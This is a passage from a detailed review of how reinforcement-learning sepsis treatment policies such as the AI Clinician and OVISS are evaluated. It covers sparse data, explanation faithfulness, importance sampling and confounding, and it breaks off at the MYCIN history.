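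The AI Clinician's code discards treatments that clinicians gave fewer than five times in a state. In a state with 632 decisions, a treatment they gave six times was therefore eligible, even though it made up less than 1% of those decisions. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in their 2019 reply to critics that the policy does not suggest decisions that clinicians almost never made, but a minimum count can't guarantee this. Requiring a minimum share of the decisions in each state would.

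Ji and colleagues also read the medical notes of a patient who had been in that state. She was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Radiology had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors had sharply reduced or stopped both treatments and were using diuretics to remove fluid. The policy recommended restarting both treatments at larger doses, which would probably have put more fluid in her lungs. That recommendation is hard to justify given her notes.

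### How training data produce strange recommendations

The policy that Ji and colleagues examined overtreated mildly ill patients. As mentioned earlier, the policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained in 2018 gave the sickest patients minimal treatment. Scarce data can explain both errors. Clinicians seldom treat mildly ill patients aggressively or leave very ill ones untreated, so the records contain few examples of either.

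Suppose that 60% of patients in a very severe state died after aggressive treatment. The AI Clinician's rewards would give that treatment a value of −20. If no clinician withheld treatment in that state, an algorithm that starts every estimate at 0 will rank withholding treatment higher. A few recorded cases can also mislead the algorithm. If clinicians left five patients untreated because they were less ill than their readings suggested, and four survived, the estimated value of no treatment would be 60.

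Gottesman and colleagues also trained a policy that could decide only when to intubate (put a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The algorithm had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When the team trained a policy that could also choose fluids and vasopressors, the overuse disappeared.

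Reviewers can suspect this problem when, in most disagreements, the policy recommends more of the same treatment, and they can test for it by retraining the policy with more options. The AI Clinician may have this problem too, because it can choose only fluids and vasopressors, even when a patient needs a different antibiotic or an operation.

Reading cases can also expose errors in how researchers prepared the data. Ji and colleagues chose one man's case because he had died even though their model predicted survival in all five courses of illness they simulated for him. His notes described advanced lung cancer, which fluids and vasopressors could not have treated. Two of the simulated courses also ended after only four hours.

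They traced such early endings partly to the way the code handles long stays. It cuts each record off after 20 steps and adds a final transition to survival or death, so patients who were still in intensive care at step 20 appear to leave then, even if they were very ill. Because the model does not include how long a patient has been there, it spreads these false departures over all the steps and overestimates the chance that a newly arrived patient will leave at once.

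The model also predicted many discharges that doctors would find implausible. Among real stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% of simulated stays under the learned policy. Some of this gap comes from the policy's heavier use of vasopressors, but doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before they leave intensive care.

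### The reconstruction by Jeter and colleagues

An earlier attempt to rebuild the AI Clinician led to a public dispute. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, wrote their own code because the original was not yet public. Their version also differed from the original in its patients and time steps.

| | AI Clinician | Reconstruction |
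|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III |
| Size of dataset | 17,083 admissions | 5,366 patients |
| Treatment received | About a third had a vasopressor | Every patient had fluids and a vasopressor |
| Mortality | About 19% | 40% |
| Time step | Four hours | One hour |

The reconstructed policy looked good by its estimated value. The best version scored 40, which corresponds to a mortality of about 30%, compared with 40% under the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues plotted the policy's recommendations for one patient. Between about hours 20 and 35, the policy recommended no treatment, even though the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg for much of that time.

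Komorowski and colleagues replied that the example came from a "cherry-picked" patient and a different model, so it showed nothing about the AI Clinician's behaviour. The patient's clinicians had tolerated a very low MAP for hours, and they added that such an unusual case perhaps should not have been in the training data. They also objected to using only patients who had received both treatments, because this leaves out patients who never needed them, and deciding when to start a treatment is one of the hardest parts of medicine.

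The reply is right that one patient cannot show how often a policy fails, and the reconstruction differs too much from the original to be strong evidence about it. Still, a policy built by similar methods evidently failed seriously despite its high estimated value. The hazard scenarios, in which the AI Clinician left very low blood pressure untreated less often than clinicians did, are better evidence about the original, though they do not rule out long untreated episodes in individual patients.

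Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the original patient model fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues reported that simulated stays averaged 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42 in the records. Ji and colleagues later showed why a matching average is not enough to establish a good fit. In their reproduction, real stays peaked at an intermediate length, while short stays were the most common in the simulation and longer ones became steadily rarer. Their criticism is harder to dismiss than the one based on the 2019 reconstruction because they used the released code and a similar set of patients.

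### The random-forest dispute

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues used random forests to support their claim that the AI Clinician's decisions were clinically interpretable. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The team trained forests to use patients' data to predict whether clinicians gave a drug and whether the policy recommended it, ignoring the dose. They then ranked the variables by importance to the predictions and found that the policy relied mainly on medically sensible ones.

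Jeter and colleagues made three objections. The first was that the method shows only which variables make the policy differ from clinicians, not why the policy chooses its doses. They imagined a policy that copies clinicians but withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The method would identify other illnesses as important, but it would not show any medical reason for how the policy treats the remaining patients.

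Komorowski and colleagues answered that this was exactly the information they wanted. But in their example, a policy could sensibly consider other illnesses and still make a terrible decision by withdrawing treatment because of them. Importance scores don't show the direction of a variable's effect. If one policy gives a vasopressor whenever MAP is below 65 and another gives it whenever MAP is above 65, MAP will be the most important variable for both.

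Separate forests for the clinicians and the policy don't directly measure what makes their decisions differ. A forest trained to predict disagreements would measure this directly. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues recommended asking which variables predict disagreement.

Jeter and colleagues also claimed that the rankings for clinicians and the policy should have been almost identical, so the differences between them were random. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the forests were predicting different things, because the policy sometimes recommends a drug where clinicians gave none. That is correct, but some of the differences between the rankings could still be random.

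Repeating the analysis would show how much the ranking of variables by importance varies. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) retrained the sepsis policy of Jia and colleagues ten times and ranked the variables for each version. The leading variables' scores varied so much that their ranges overlapped, and the team concluded that the method was not useful for evaluating this policy. Some of the variation may have come from real differences between the ten policies, which could have relied on different variables. Refitting the random forest ten times to a single policy would show how much variation comes from the forest itself.

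The last objection was that a ranking over all patients and times cannot explain a recommendation for one patient. Komorowski and colleagues agreed.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

A *global* explanation describes how a policy behaves across all patients, and a *local* explanation gives the reasons for a single recommendation. Developers can use global explanations to look for faults, but a doctor deciding on a dose needs a local explanation.

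Both kinds of explanation can sound right and be false. For example, a fall in a patient's urine output may seem to explain a recommendation to give fluid. But if the policy mostly repeats the previous dose, as the one that Gross verified may do, urine output had little effect on the recommendation. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the policy does. Testing this requires an experiment on the policy, because a clinician can judge only whether the explanation makes medical sense.

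### Changing one input

The simplest experiment changes one input and keeps the others the same. In the example, an analyst would raise the patient's urine output to normal. If the policy still recommends the same amount of fluid, low urine output probably isn't the reason.

Gross used two versions of this method. In *pruning*, the analyst cuts all the neural network's connections from one input and recalculates the survival probability in the patient model, which gives a global explanation. In *permutation*, the analyst leaves the network intact, shuffles an input's values between patients, and measures how the recommended actions change. The analyst can calculate this change for each state, so permutation can also give a local explanation. Both versions identified the previous four hours' fluid as the most important input, which makes that finding more credible.

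Changing one input to see whether it affects a recommendation can fail when several inputs carry the same information. If a policy receives the mean, upper and lower blood pressures, changing only the mean may have no effect because the policy can use the other two. It also produces an impossible set of readings, since a blood pressure of 90/48 does not go with a mean of 80. Analysts should change related inputs together and keep them within values that occur in the records.

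They should also write down beforehand which way the dose should move. For example, lowering all three pressures should not reduce the recommended vasopressor dose. In the AI Clinician, a small change has no effect unless it moves the patient into another of the 750 groups, in which case the dose can jump.

### Fitting a simple tree to the policy

A decision tree reaches a recommendation through a short series of tests, such as whether mean arterial pressure is below 60. Developers can train one to imitate a complicated policy and show it to clinicians as an explanation. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, note that most work on interpretable reinforcement learning uses methods like this to explain neural networks that have already been trained. They prefer policies that are interpretable from the start.

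To test such a tree, an analyst measures how often it matches the policy on patients whose data were not used to train either one. The overall match rate is not enough, because it can hide a low rate where the policy disagrees with clinicians. Suppose the policy disagrees with clinicians at a fifth of decisions, and the tree matches the policy at 60% of those and 97.5% of the rest. The overall match rate is then 90%, but the tree's recommendation differs from the policy's in 40% of the cases that reviewers most need to understand.

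A tree can also predict the policy's action from a variable the policy doesn't use. If lactate rises and falls with the previous dose, a tree that splits on lactate may match a policy that uses only the previous dose. The analyst should therefore change the inputs the tree uses and check whether the policy's recommendation changes as the tree predicts.

### Learning a simple policy from the start

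Matsson and colleagues use decision trees as the policy, which avoids a gap between the policy and its explanation. They fit the trees to clinicians' decisions, so that each tree groups patients whom clinicians treated similarly. In its simplest form, the policy recommends the most common treatment in the patient's group.

This approach was tested on data from 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. Arthritis patients often stay on the same drug for a long time, so one tree predicts whether a patient will switch and another predicts the new treatment. A clinician can follow each tree's questions directly. For instance, among patients who had been taking no antirheumatic drug or only a conventional one, those with more active disease were more likely to switch.

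The trees predicted clinicians' choices about as well as a neural network that used patients' full history. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the trees scored 94.9 in arthritis and 86.8 in sepsis, while the network scored 91.8 and 88.1. The trees' predicted probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies on average. This is easier to achieve in sepsis, because most of the 25 treatments are rare and a prediction near zero will usually be close.

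Because the tree is the policy, its questions describe exactly how it reaches a recommendation. Researchers still need to test whether the tree describes clinicians' practice accurately and whether retraining on another sample of patients produces similar questions. Even if the tree passes both tests, a question about the previous drug may predict the next drug without giving a medical reason for it.

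Staying close to common practice also makes the policy easier to evaluate. In sepsis, the estimate of survival under the policy had an effective sample size of 64 out of 2,297 test patients, compared with 2 to 19 for the four reinforcement learning policies. But a policy that always recommends the most common treatment in a group can't recommend a less common one that works better. Matsson and colleagues tried a version that chose whichever of the three most common treatments had the best average outcome. Its effective sample size in sepsis was only 7, and unrecorded differences between patients could make its choices look better than they are.

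### Showing the past cases behind an estimate

Reviewers can also ask which past cases have the most effect on an estimate of how well a policy would do. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure this by leaving out one recorded step at a time:

influence = |estimate without the step − estimate with it| ÷ |estimate with it|

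If removing one step changes an estimate from −0.20 to −0.26, that step has an influence of 30%. A clinician reviews the influential steps and judges whether they are typical of how patients respond.

The team applied it to treatment for low blood pressure, using 6,863 steps from 346 intensive care stays. Six steps had an influence above 5%, and one had an influence of 29%. In that step, the patient's recorded blood pressure dropped sharply but nobody treated it. An intensive care specialist saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was an error or a brief, harmless dip. After the team replaced the reading with the last normal value, 80 mm Hg, the step no longer had a large influence.

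In another of the six, a patient suddenly got worse but received treatment only in the next step. The specialist attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier removed the excessive influence.

The faithfulness test is part of the method, since it recalculates the estimate without the step. But it can miss an error when there are other similar ones, because removing one leaves the others in place. Reviewers should also correct errors by a rule that applies to all the records. If they correct only the cases that look suspicious, they may bias the estimate towards the result they expect.

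These influence scores explain the estimated value of a whole policy. Calculating them for the value of one treatment in one state comes closer to explaining a single recommendation. For the woman recovering from bypass surgery, reviewers could have used such scores to find the six survivors who made the aggressive treatment look better.

### A subgroup check in maternal sepsis

A policy that is reasonable for most patients may be unsuitable for a particular group. Carey and colleagues examined this for maternal sepsis, which is sepsis during pregnancy or birth, or after birth or an abortion. They compared recommendations for 74 patients with pregnancy-related diagnoses with those for 370 other sepsis patients of the same sex and similar age. The groups had similar average SOFA scores (6.7 and 6.9) and the same mortality, about 30%.

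Clinicians had given the comparison group slightly more vasopressor than the maternal sepsis group. The policy recommended more similar treatment for the two groups than clinicians had given. Carey and colleagues counted this in the policy's favour, because doctors disagree about whether maternal sepsis needs different treatment, and some prefer to treat both groups alike until there is better evidence. They concluded that the policy appeared safe and fair for these patients, but warned that the group was too small for a strong conclusion.

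The sample could easily have missed an important difference. The policy recommended no vasopressor for 20% of the comparison group. With groups of this size, the difference between them is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Similar treatment can also be unsafe. Pregnancy changes the normal range for some readings; for example, it raises white blood cell counts. A policy that ignores this could give similar doses to two patients who need different ones. The team had hoped to use the importance rankings to check whether the policy relied on variables such as pregnancy, but the rankings were too unstable.

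The 20% figure also implies that the policy recommended a vasopressor for the other 80%. The two versions that Jia and colleagues described recommended one at 38% and 24% of decisions. If the figures measure the same thing, the recreated policy recommended a vasopressor at least twice as often as the original, and its recommendations could be wrong for both groups.

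## Relating agreement to patient outcomes

Agreement rates and case reviews don't show how patients fared, but the records do contain outcomes. In many studies, researchers use these to argue that a policy is good because patients whose doctors treated them as it recommends survived more often than other patients. This comparison can be made without a trial, but it is prone to confounding because doctors' reasons for treating patients differently often affect survival too.

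### Dose-gap curves

The AI Clinician's designers made this argument with one graph for each drug. For every patient in their test database, they averaged the dose gap over all time steps, counting it as positive when the doctor gave more than the policy recommended, then plotted mortality against the average. For both drugs, mortality was lowest when the average gap was near zero and higher among patients who received either more or less than the policy recommended.

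In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy they had learned from similar data, and it had the same U shape. They added curves for a policy that picked doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Those curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the curves for all three policies were indistinguishable.

The never-treat policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap is the dose given, and the curve shows only that patients on higher doses die more often. The other policies' curves look similar because the typical doses for all levels except the top one are close together relative to the full dose range. Unless a policy recommends the top level, the gap is therefore still close to the dose given.

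### The same curve from a drug that does nothing

An invented example shows how the U shape can arise when treatment has no effect. Suppose 1,000 patients have mild, moderate or severe illness, and their chance of dying depends only on its severity. The drug neither helps nor harms, but doctors don't know this and give more of it to sicker patients, at a low dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min or a high dose of 0.5 µg/kg/min.

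| Severity | Mortality | Patients given no drug | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20% | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Severe | 50% | 10 | 20 | 70 |

One policy never recommends the drug. Another recommends the high dose for severe illness and nothing for everyone else. Sorting the same patients by their gap from each policy gives these death rates:

| Dose gap | Never treat | Treat only severe illness |
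|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | no patients | 50.0% (5 of 10) |
| −0.4 | no patients | 50.0% (10 of 20) |
| 0 | 8.2% (50 of 610) | 11.9% (80 of 670) |
| +0.1 | 16.7% (45 of 270) | 14.0% (35 of 250) |
| +0.5 | 37.5% (45 of 120) | 20.0% (10 of 50) |

For the second policy, mortality plotted against the dose gap forms a complete U with its lowest point at zero, even though the dose had no effect on deaths. A gap can be large only if the dose given or the dose recommended is high, and high doses go with severe illness. The right arm consists of patients whom doctors thought sick enough for the drug, and the left arm of patients whom the policy classed as severe. Mortality at zero gap is no better for choosing between policies, because here it is lowest for the policy that never treats anyone.

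### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling is a more principled way to use the same outcomes. It asks how often each recorded course of treatment would have occurred under the new policy and weights the patient accordingly:

estimated value = (1 ÷ N) × sum over all N patients of (weight × return)

weight = product over all time steps of π(a | s) ÷ π₀(a | s)

Here a is the clinician's recorded action and π₀ is the clinician policy. Suppose a patient had three decisions, and clinicians choose the recorded actions for patients in the same states 50%, 80% and 25% of the time. If the new policy would have chosen all three actions with probability 1, the weight is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25) = 10. The patient counts as ten because clinicians would have chosen all three actions for only one in ten such patients.

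Most learned policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend a single action in each state. For these policies, π(a | s) is 1 if the clinician took the recommended action and 0 if not. One mismatch makes the whole product zero, so the estimate uses only the outcomes of patients whose treatment matched the policy at every step.

The average is accurate with enough patients, a correct clinician policy and a state that contains everything relevant. With few patients, it can fall far outside the possible range. Gottesman and colleagues got unweighted estimates that were wrong by many orders of magnitude on a scale where true values must lie between −100 and 100. Analysts usually switch to *weighted* importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces a bias, and it does not increase the number of matching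 patients.

The AI Clinician's designers used the weighted version, which gave the policy a median value of 84.5 and the clinicians 56.9 on their test database. Ignoring discounting, 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, compared with the 16.4% of those patients who died in hospital. Accounting for discounting would make the predicted mortality even lower. Halving deaths by changing the doses of two old treatments would be extraordinary, which is reason enough to check how many patients the estimate depends on.

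### How few courses match

Full matches become rare quickly as courses get longer. If a policy agrees with clinicians at 90% of steps, and the steps are independent, it matches a 13-step course in full 0.9¹³ = 25% of the time. Lower agreement leaves almost nothing:

| Agreement per step | 4-step courses fully matched | 13-step courses fully matched |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 25% |
| 70% | 24% | 1% |
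| 50% | 6% | 0.01% |

In Gottesman and colleagues' data, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had treatment that matched the learned policy, and so a non-zero weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. A policy that always took the clinicians' most common action gave more patients a non-zero weight, but still only 167, with an average stay of 6 steps.

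Even 25 is a generous count, because a few patients can dominate. If five matching patients have weights of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first supplies 71% of the total. A common formula for the effective sample size takes this into account:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

For these five patients it gives 14² ÷ 104 = 1.9.

Steps in real records aren't independent, and agreement tends to cluster in certain patients, such as those who need no drug at any point. More courses may then match than the table suggests, but the matched patients are less typical. In the 2018 experiment, one weighted estimator ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, including the doctors'. For that policy, it used only patients who had received neither drug, and they were at low risk to begin with. In principle the weights should correct for this, because a very sick patient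 whom doctors left untreated would get a very large weight, but they can't do so if the test set contains no such patient.

Another estimator, which combines the weights with a model of how patients respond, did favour the learned policy, but that model was far too optimistic. With the team's discount factor of 0.95 and 13 steps, a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 51, yet the model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. Reaching that value would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care much sooner. The learned policy's advantage disappeared with the estimator that did not use the model.

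Evaluating a policy that gives some probability to several actions keeps more patients in the estimate. Sun and Tang softened the policy by mixing 10% of the clinician policy into the recommendation, so each mismatch multiplies the weight by 0.1 instead of 0. A treatment course with one mismatch still counts a little, but three mismatches multiply its weight by 0.001. The result describes the softened policy, so it applies to the original only if doctors would depart from the original's advice about as often as the mixture does.

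### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study to link agreement with survival concerns a single decision, when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Doctors may add vasopressin to norepinephrine as a second vasopressor, but there is little trial evidence on when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that chose each hour whether to start the drug. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

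The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37. Using weighted importance sampling, the policy's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 Californian patients kept for testing, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129).

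For the main result, the team classified the care given in each hour as similar to the policy or different from it, and related this to death in hospital. They weighted the data by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment received, so that decisions that were unusual for a given kind of patient counted more. The odds of death were lower where care was similar, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). If 41% of patients would otherwise die, this corresponds to a fall to about 36%.

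This is a much better analysis than a dose-gap curve, since it adjusts for measured severity hour by hour and uses patients from many hospitals. But doctors and the policy rarely agreed on when to start vasopressin, which is the decision that matters. Among 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors eventually gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. Nearly all the agreement must come from hours when both held off or vasopressin was already running. The policy never recommended the drug for another 1,333 external patients, so at most 1,671 courses (about 16%) could match from start to finish.

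The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a May 2025 appraisal for intensive care doctors, notes that such small overlap gives a few patients very high weights. The team capped the weights to keep the result stable, but capping adds bias, and The Bottom Line would have liked to know how many were capped. It also questions the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each hour survived. Under this reward alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44.

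Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how easily hidden differences between patients could explain their result. They report an E-value of 1.46, the strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both agreement and death to account for the whole finding. The formula is

E = r + √(r × (r − 1))

where r is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. Because death was common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here r = 1 ÷ √0.81 = 1.11, and E = 1.46. The same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27. An unrecorded factor that raised both risks by about 27% could therefore make the result compatible with no effect. The source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it are not in the model, and either could plausibly matter that much.

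They also looked for associations that should not exist, such as one between agreement and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found none that was statistically significant. But the odds ratio in the odd-hour test was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. The reciprocal of the main finding's odds ratio, 1.23, lies within that interval, so the test could not have ruled out a spurious association of the same size.

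Two other results should lower confidence. The association with mortality was no longer significant when the team used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. Agreement was also associated with less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49), whereas randomised trials of vasopressin have found little improvement in kidney function, according to The Bottom Line. Those trials did not test this timing rule, so a real benefit remains possible, but it seems more likely that the patients whose treatment agreed with the rule were healthier.

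Readers can easily mistake the association for a forecast. *ABC’S of AI*, a 2026 guide to help clinicians interpret such studies, describes OVISS as projecting a reduction in mortality if the model had guided treatment. The regression estimates only how outcomes differed between hours when care was similar to the model's recommendations and hours when it was different, after adjustment for what the records contain. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a current randomised trial of when to start vasopressin.

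### Two sedation policies with opposite results

Two policies can both agree closely with clinicians yet differ when compared with patient outcomes, so close agreement is not enough to make a policy safe. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* trained two such policies, using data from 47,144 intensive care stays, to set hourly doses of opioids, propofol and two other kinds of sedative. The first policy's reward counted only pain, while the second's also counted death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight. Training kept both policies close to the recorded doses, and both had high average agreement with clinicians on the stays held back for testing.

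The team then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare patients' ranks on two measures and run from −1 to 1. Patients whose doctors agreed more with the pain-only policy died slightly more often (0.119), while those whose doctors agreed more with the joint policy died less often (−0.316). One therefore could not tell from the average agreement whether higher agreement went with more deaths or fewer.

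The contrast comes from patients with many other illnesses. The pain-only policy tended to reinforce these patients' typical dosing of more opioid and less propofol, while the joint policy moved away from it. It makes sense that a survival reward would make a difference for these patients. In one very ill patient whom the team examined, the joint policy's lower opioid doses fit guidelines for frail people.

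But confounding would produce the same pattern. People with many illnesses die more often whichever sedative they receive. If they are also the patients on whom doctors and the joint policy disagree, agreement will be correlated with survival even when the choice of drug has no effect. The pain-only policy's opposite correlation can arise if the confounding runs the other way. The team calls its findings preliminary and lists confounding among their limits. Recalculating the correlations among patients with a similar burden of illness would show how much of the contrast between the policies remains.

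A rank correlation also does not account for how much agreement differs between patients. When most patients have high scores, two patients scoring 0.97 and 0.98 may be far apart in rank, even though their doctors departed from the policy by almost the same amount.

### Regressing outcomes on disagreement

Regression can include severity directly. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* to compare policies trained with different rewards. For one reward, a language model graded discharge summaries by how well the patient's illness went. Off-policy estimates would have measured each policy by its own reward, so they compared the policies' associations with the same set of outcomes.

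At each step, they measured the distance between the recommended and recorded treatments:

distance = √(fluid difference² + vasopressor difference²)

They averaged this over each patient's steps, rescaled it so that one unit was one standard deviation, and fitted

log-odds of death = β₀ + β₁ × average distance + terms for baseline severity

The severity terms were age, organ failure score, other illnesses, lactate, mechanical ventilation, and heart rate relative to blood pressure. A positive β₁ means that patients whose treatment differed more from the policy's died more often. The team also included a random policy as a control, which should have a β₁ near zero. They fitted the model first to American data from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of MIMIC-III, and then to data from 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

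| Reward used to train the policy | β₁ for death, MIMIC-IV (95% interval) | β₁ for death, Amsterdam (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.48 (0.40 to 0.55) | 0.54 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Survival only | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) | 0.58 (0.47 to 0.70) |
| Organ failure, lactate and survival | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) | 0.60 (0.47 to 0.72) |
| Early-warning score and survival | 0.31 (0.24 to 0.38) | 0.31 (0.20 to 0.43) |
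| None (random policy) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.06) | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.37) |

A coefficient of 0.48 means that the odds of death are e^0.48, or 1.62, times as high for each additional standard deviation of distance. The random policy works as a control in the American data but not in the Amsterdam data, where patients whose treatment was further from random choices had 27% higher odds of death per standard deviation. That association is nearly as strong as the one for the policy trained on the early-warning score. Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent in both datasets, which understates the Amsterdam result.

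Even in the American data, the random policy was not neutral for every outcome, since patients whose doses were further from it came out of shock about four hours sooner per standard deviation of distance. This distance can be related to outcomes because it depends on how extreme the actual dose was. If it is measured in dose levels numbered 0 to 4, a patient on level 0 or level 4 is on average 2 levels from a random choice, while a patient on level 2 is 1.2 levels away. A large distance therefore marks a healthier patient where most of the extreme doses are zeros, but may mark a sicker one where many are at the top level. That could explain the Amsterdam result, as could the lack of data there on patients' other illnesses.

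A never-treat policy would have been a harder control. If its β₁ were similar to the trained policies', the regression could not be used as evidence for them. Patients further from the policy trained on discharge summaries also received more of both drugs, which Tan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment. That may be right, but distance from a policy that treats sparingly partly measures how much treatment a patient received, as in the invented example. The regression adjusts only for severity at baseline, so it does not account for a patient who deteriorates on the second day, gets more of the drugs, moves further from the policy and is more likely to die.

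### Ranking patients by dose difference

Some studies reduce the dose-gap curve to a single score. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, pick equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, N of each. They rank all 2N by the difference between the policy's dose and the doctor's, and calculate

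ω = survivors among the first N patients ÷ N

ω is the share of survivors in half of a sample, although the paper calls it the probability that the policy approaches the optimal one. Half of the full sample survived, so a ranking unrelated to survival scores 50%.

The printed procedure has a sign error. It subtracts the doctor's dose from the policy's, sorts the differences in ascending order, and describes the first N patients as those with the smallest difference. But ascending order puts the most negative values first, and these belong to patients who received far more than the policy recommends. Suppose four patients have differences of −0.5, −0.1, 0 and +0.3, and only the middle two survived. With N = 2, ranking by signed difference selects the patients at −0.5 and −0.1, so ω is 50%, whereas ranking by absolute difference selects those at 0 and −0.1, so ω is 100%.

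The published results suggest that the team used absolute differences in practice. One of their policies, trained with a hand-written penalty for high doses, recommended almost no vasopressor. Its signed differences would be close to the negative of the doctors' doses, so the patients on the highest doses would come first and ω should be below 50%, but its ω for vasopressors was about 60%.

Using absolute differences corrects the arithmetic but does not remove the confounding. Fang and colleagues reject that policy as too conservative to treat anyone effectively, yet it scored well above the 51% of their baseline, a standard learning method. Their preferred policy reached 65%, the highest vasopressor score in the study, and never recommended more than 0.11 µg/kg/min. In the invented example, where the drug does nothing, never treating anyone would also score about 65%. One would expect a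 score in that range from ranking patients by how much vasopressor they needed.

### What adjustment for severity can repair

Adjustment works if the records contain the confounder. In the invented example, comparing patients only with others of the same severity removes the U, because mortality at each severity level stays the same across gaps, at 5%, 20% or 50%. The OVISS weights and the regression terms make the same comparison with many variables at once.

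Adjustment fails when doctors respond to something that the records lack. Suppose half of the 300 moderately ill patients have mottled skin, which nobody recorded. Of the patients with mottled skin, 30% die, compared with 10% of the others, so overall mortality in the group is still 20%. Doctors notice the mottling and give the drug to 130 of the 150 patients who have it and to 70 of the 150 who don't. Then 46 of the 200 treated patients (23%) and 14 of the 100 untreated patients (14%) die. The never-treat policy again appears to save lives, even among patients with the same recorded severity.

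Severity that changes over time is harder to handle, even with perfect records. Lactate at hour 12, for example, affects the next dose, so an analyst needs to adjust for it. But it also results from earlier doses, and holding it constant in an ordinary regression removes part of their effect from the estimate. Weighting each decision by its probability, as OVISS did, avoids this problem if the estimated probabilities are right.

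Adjusting for severity doesn't correct bias from a poorly chosen start of follow-up. If an analyst compares patients who started vasopressin within six hours with those who did not, a patient who died in the second hour before receiving it is counted in the group that did not, although the doctor may have been about to start it. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk*, a 2026 study of patients with cirrhosis, addressed this by defining eligibility, the start of follow-up and the treatment groups before fitting any model. It also focused on patients for whom doctors' choices varied. Unlike OVISS, it found no kidney benefit from early vasopressin, but it does not refute the OVISS result because it did not require patients to have sepsis. It also had no direct measure of blood volume or active bleeding.

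Nor can adjustment supply comparisons that the records lack, although a regression will still return an answer by extending the pattern from milder cases.

*How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) suggests that unrecorded differences between patients could affect outcomes more than doses do, though how much they matter is uncertain. Using hourly records from 33,779 patients, the team trained models to predict how sepsis severity would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Models that received the fluid and vasopressor doses did hardly better than models that did not, and replacing the true doses with shuffled ones barely increased the error. Yet doctors' doses varied in ways that the patients' recorded state could not predict. Park and colleagues suggest that differences in outcome may come mostly from unobserved features of patients or from chance, but they acknowledge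 that their models may also have failed to learn what the doses do. If doses do explain so little of what happens to patients, a strong link between following a policy's doses and surviving is more likely to reflect which patients received those doses.

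## Having clinicians judge and use the recommendations

Past outcomes provide little evidence about treatments that doctors seldom gave, so developers also ask clinicians to evaluate a policy's recommendations. Experts can rate the recommendations on paper, which shows whether they are acceptable. Testing whether they lead to better decisions requires an experiment that compares working clinicians' choices with and without them.

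### MYCIN and the blinded review

The template for expert review dates from the 1970s. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, chose antibiotics for serious infections using rules its developers had drawn from specialists' knowledge, rather than a policy learned from records. Its evaluators faced the same difficulty as evaluators of learned policies, because several treatments could be reasonable for one patient.

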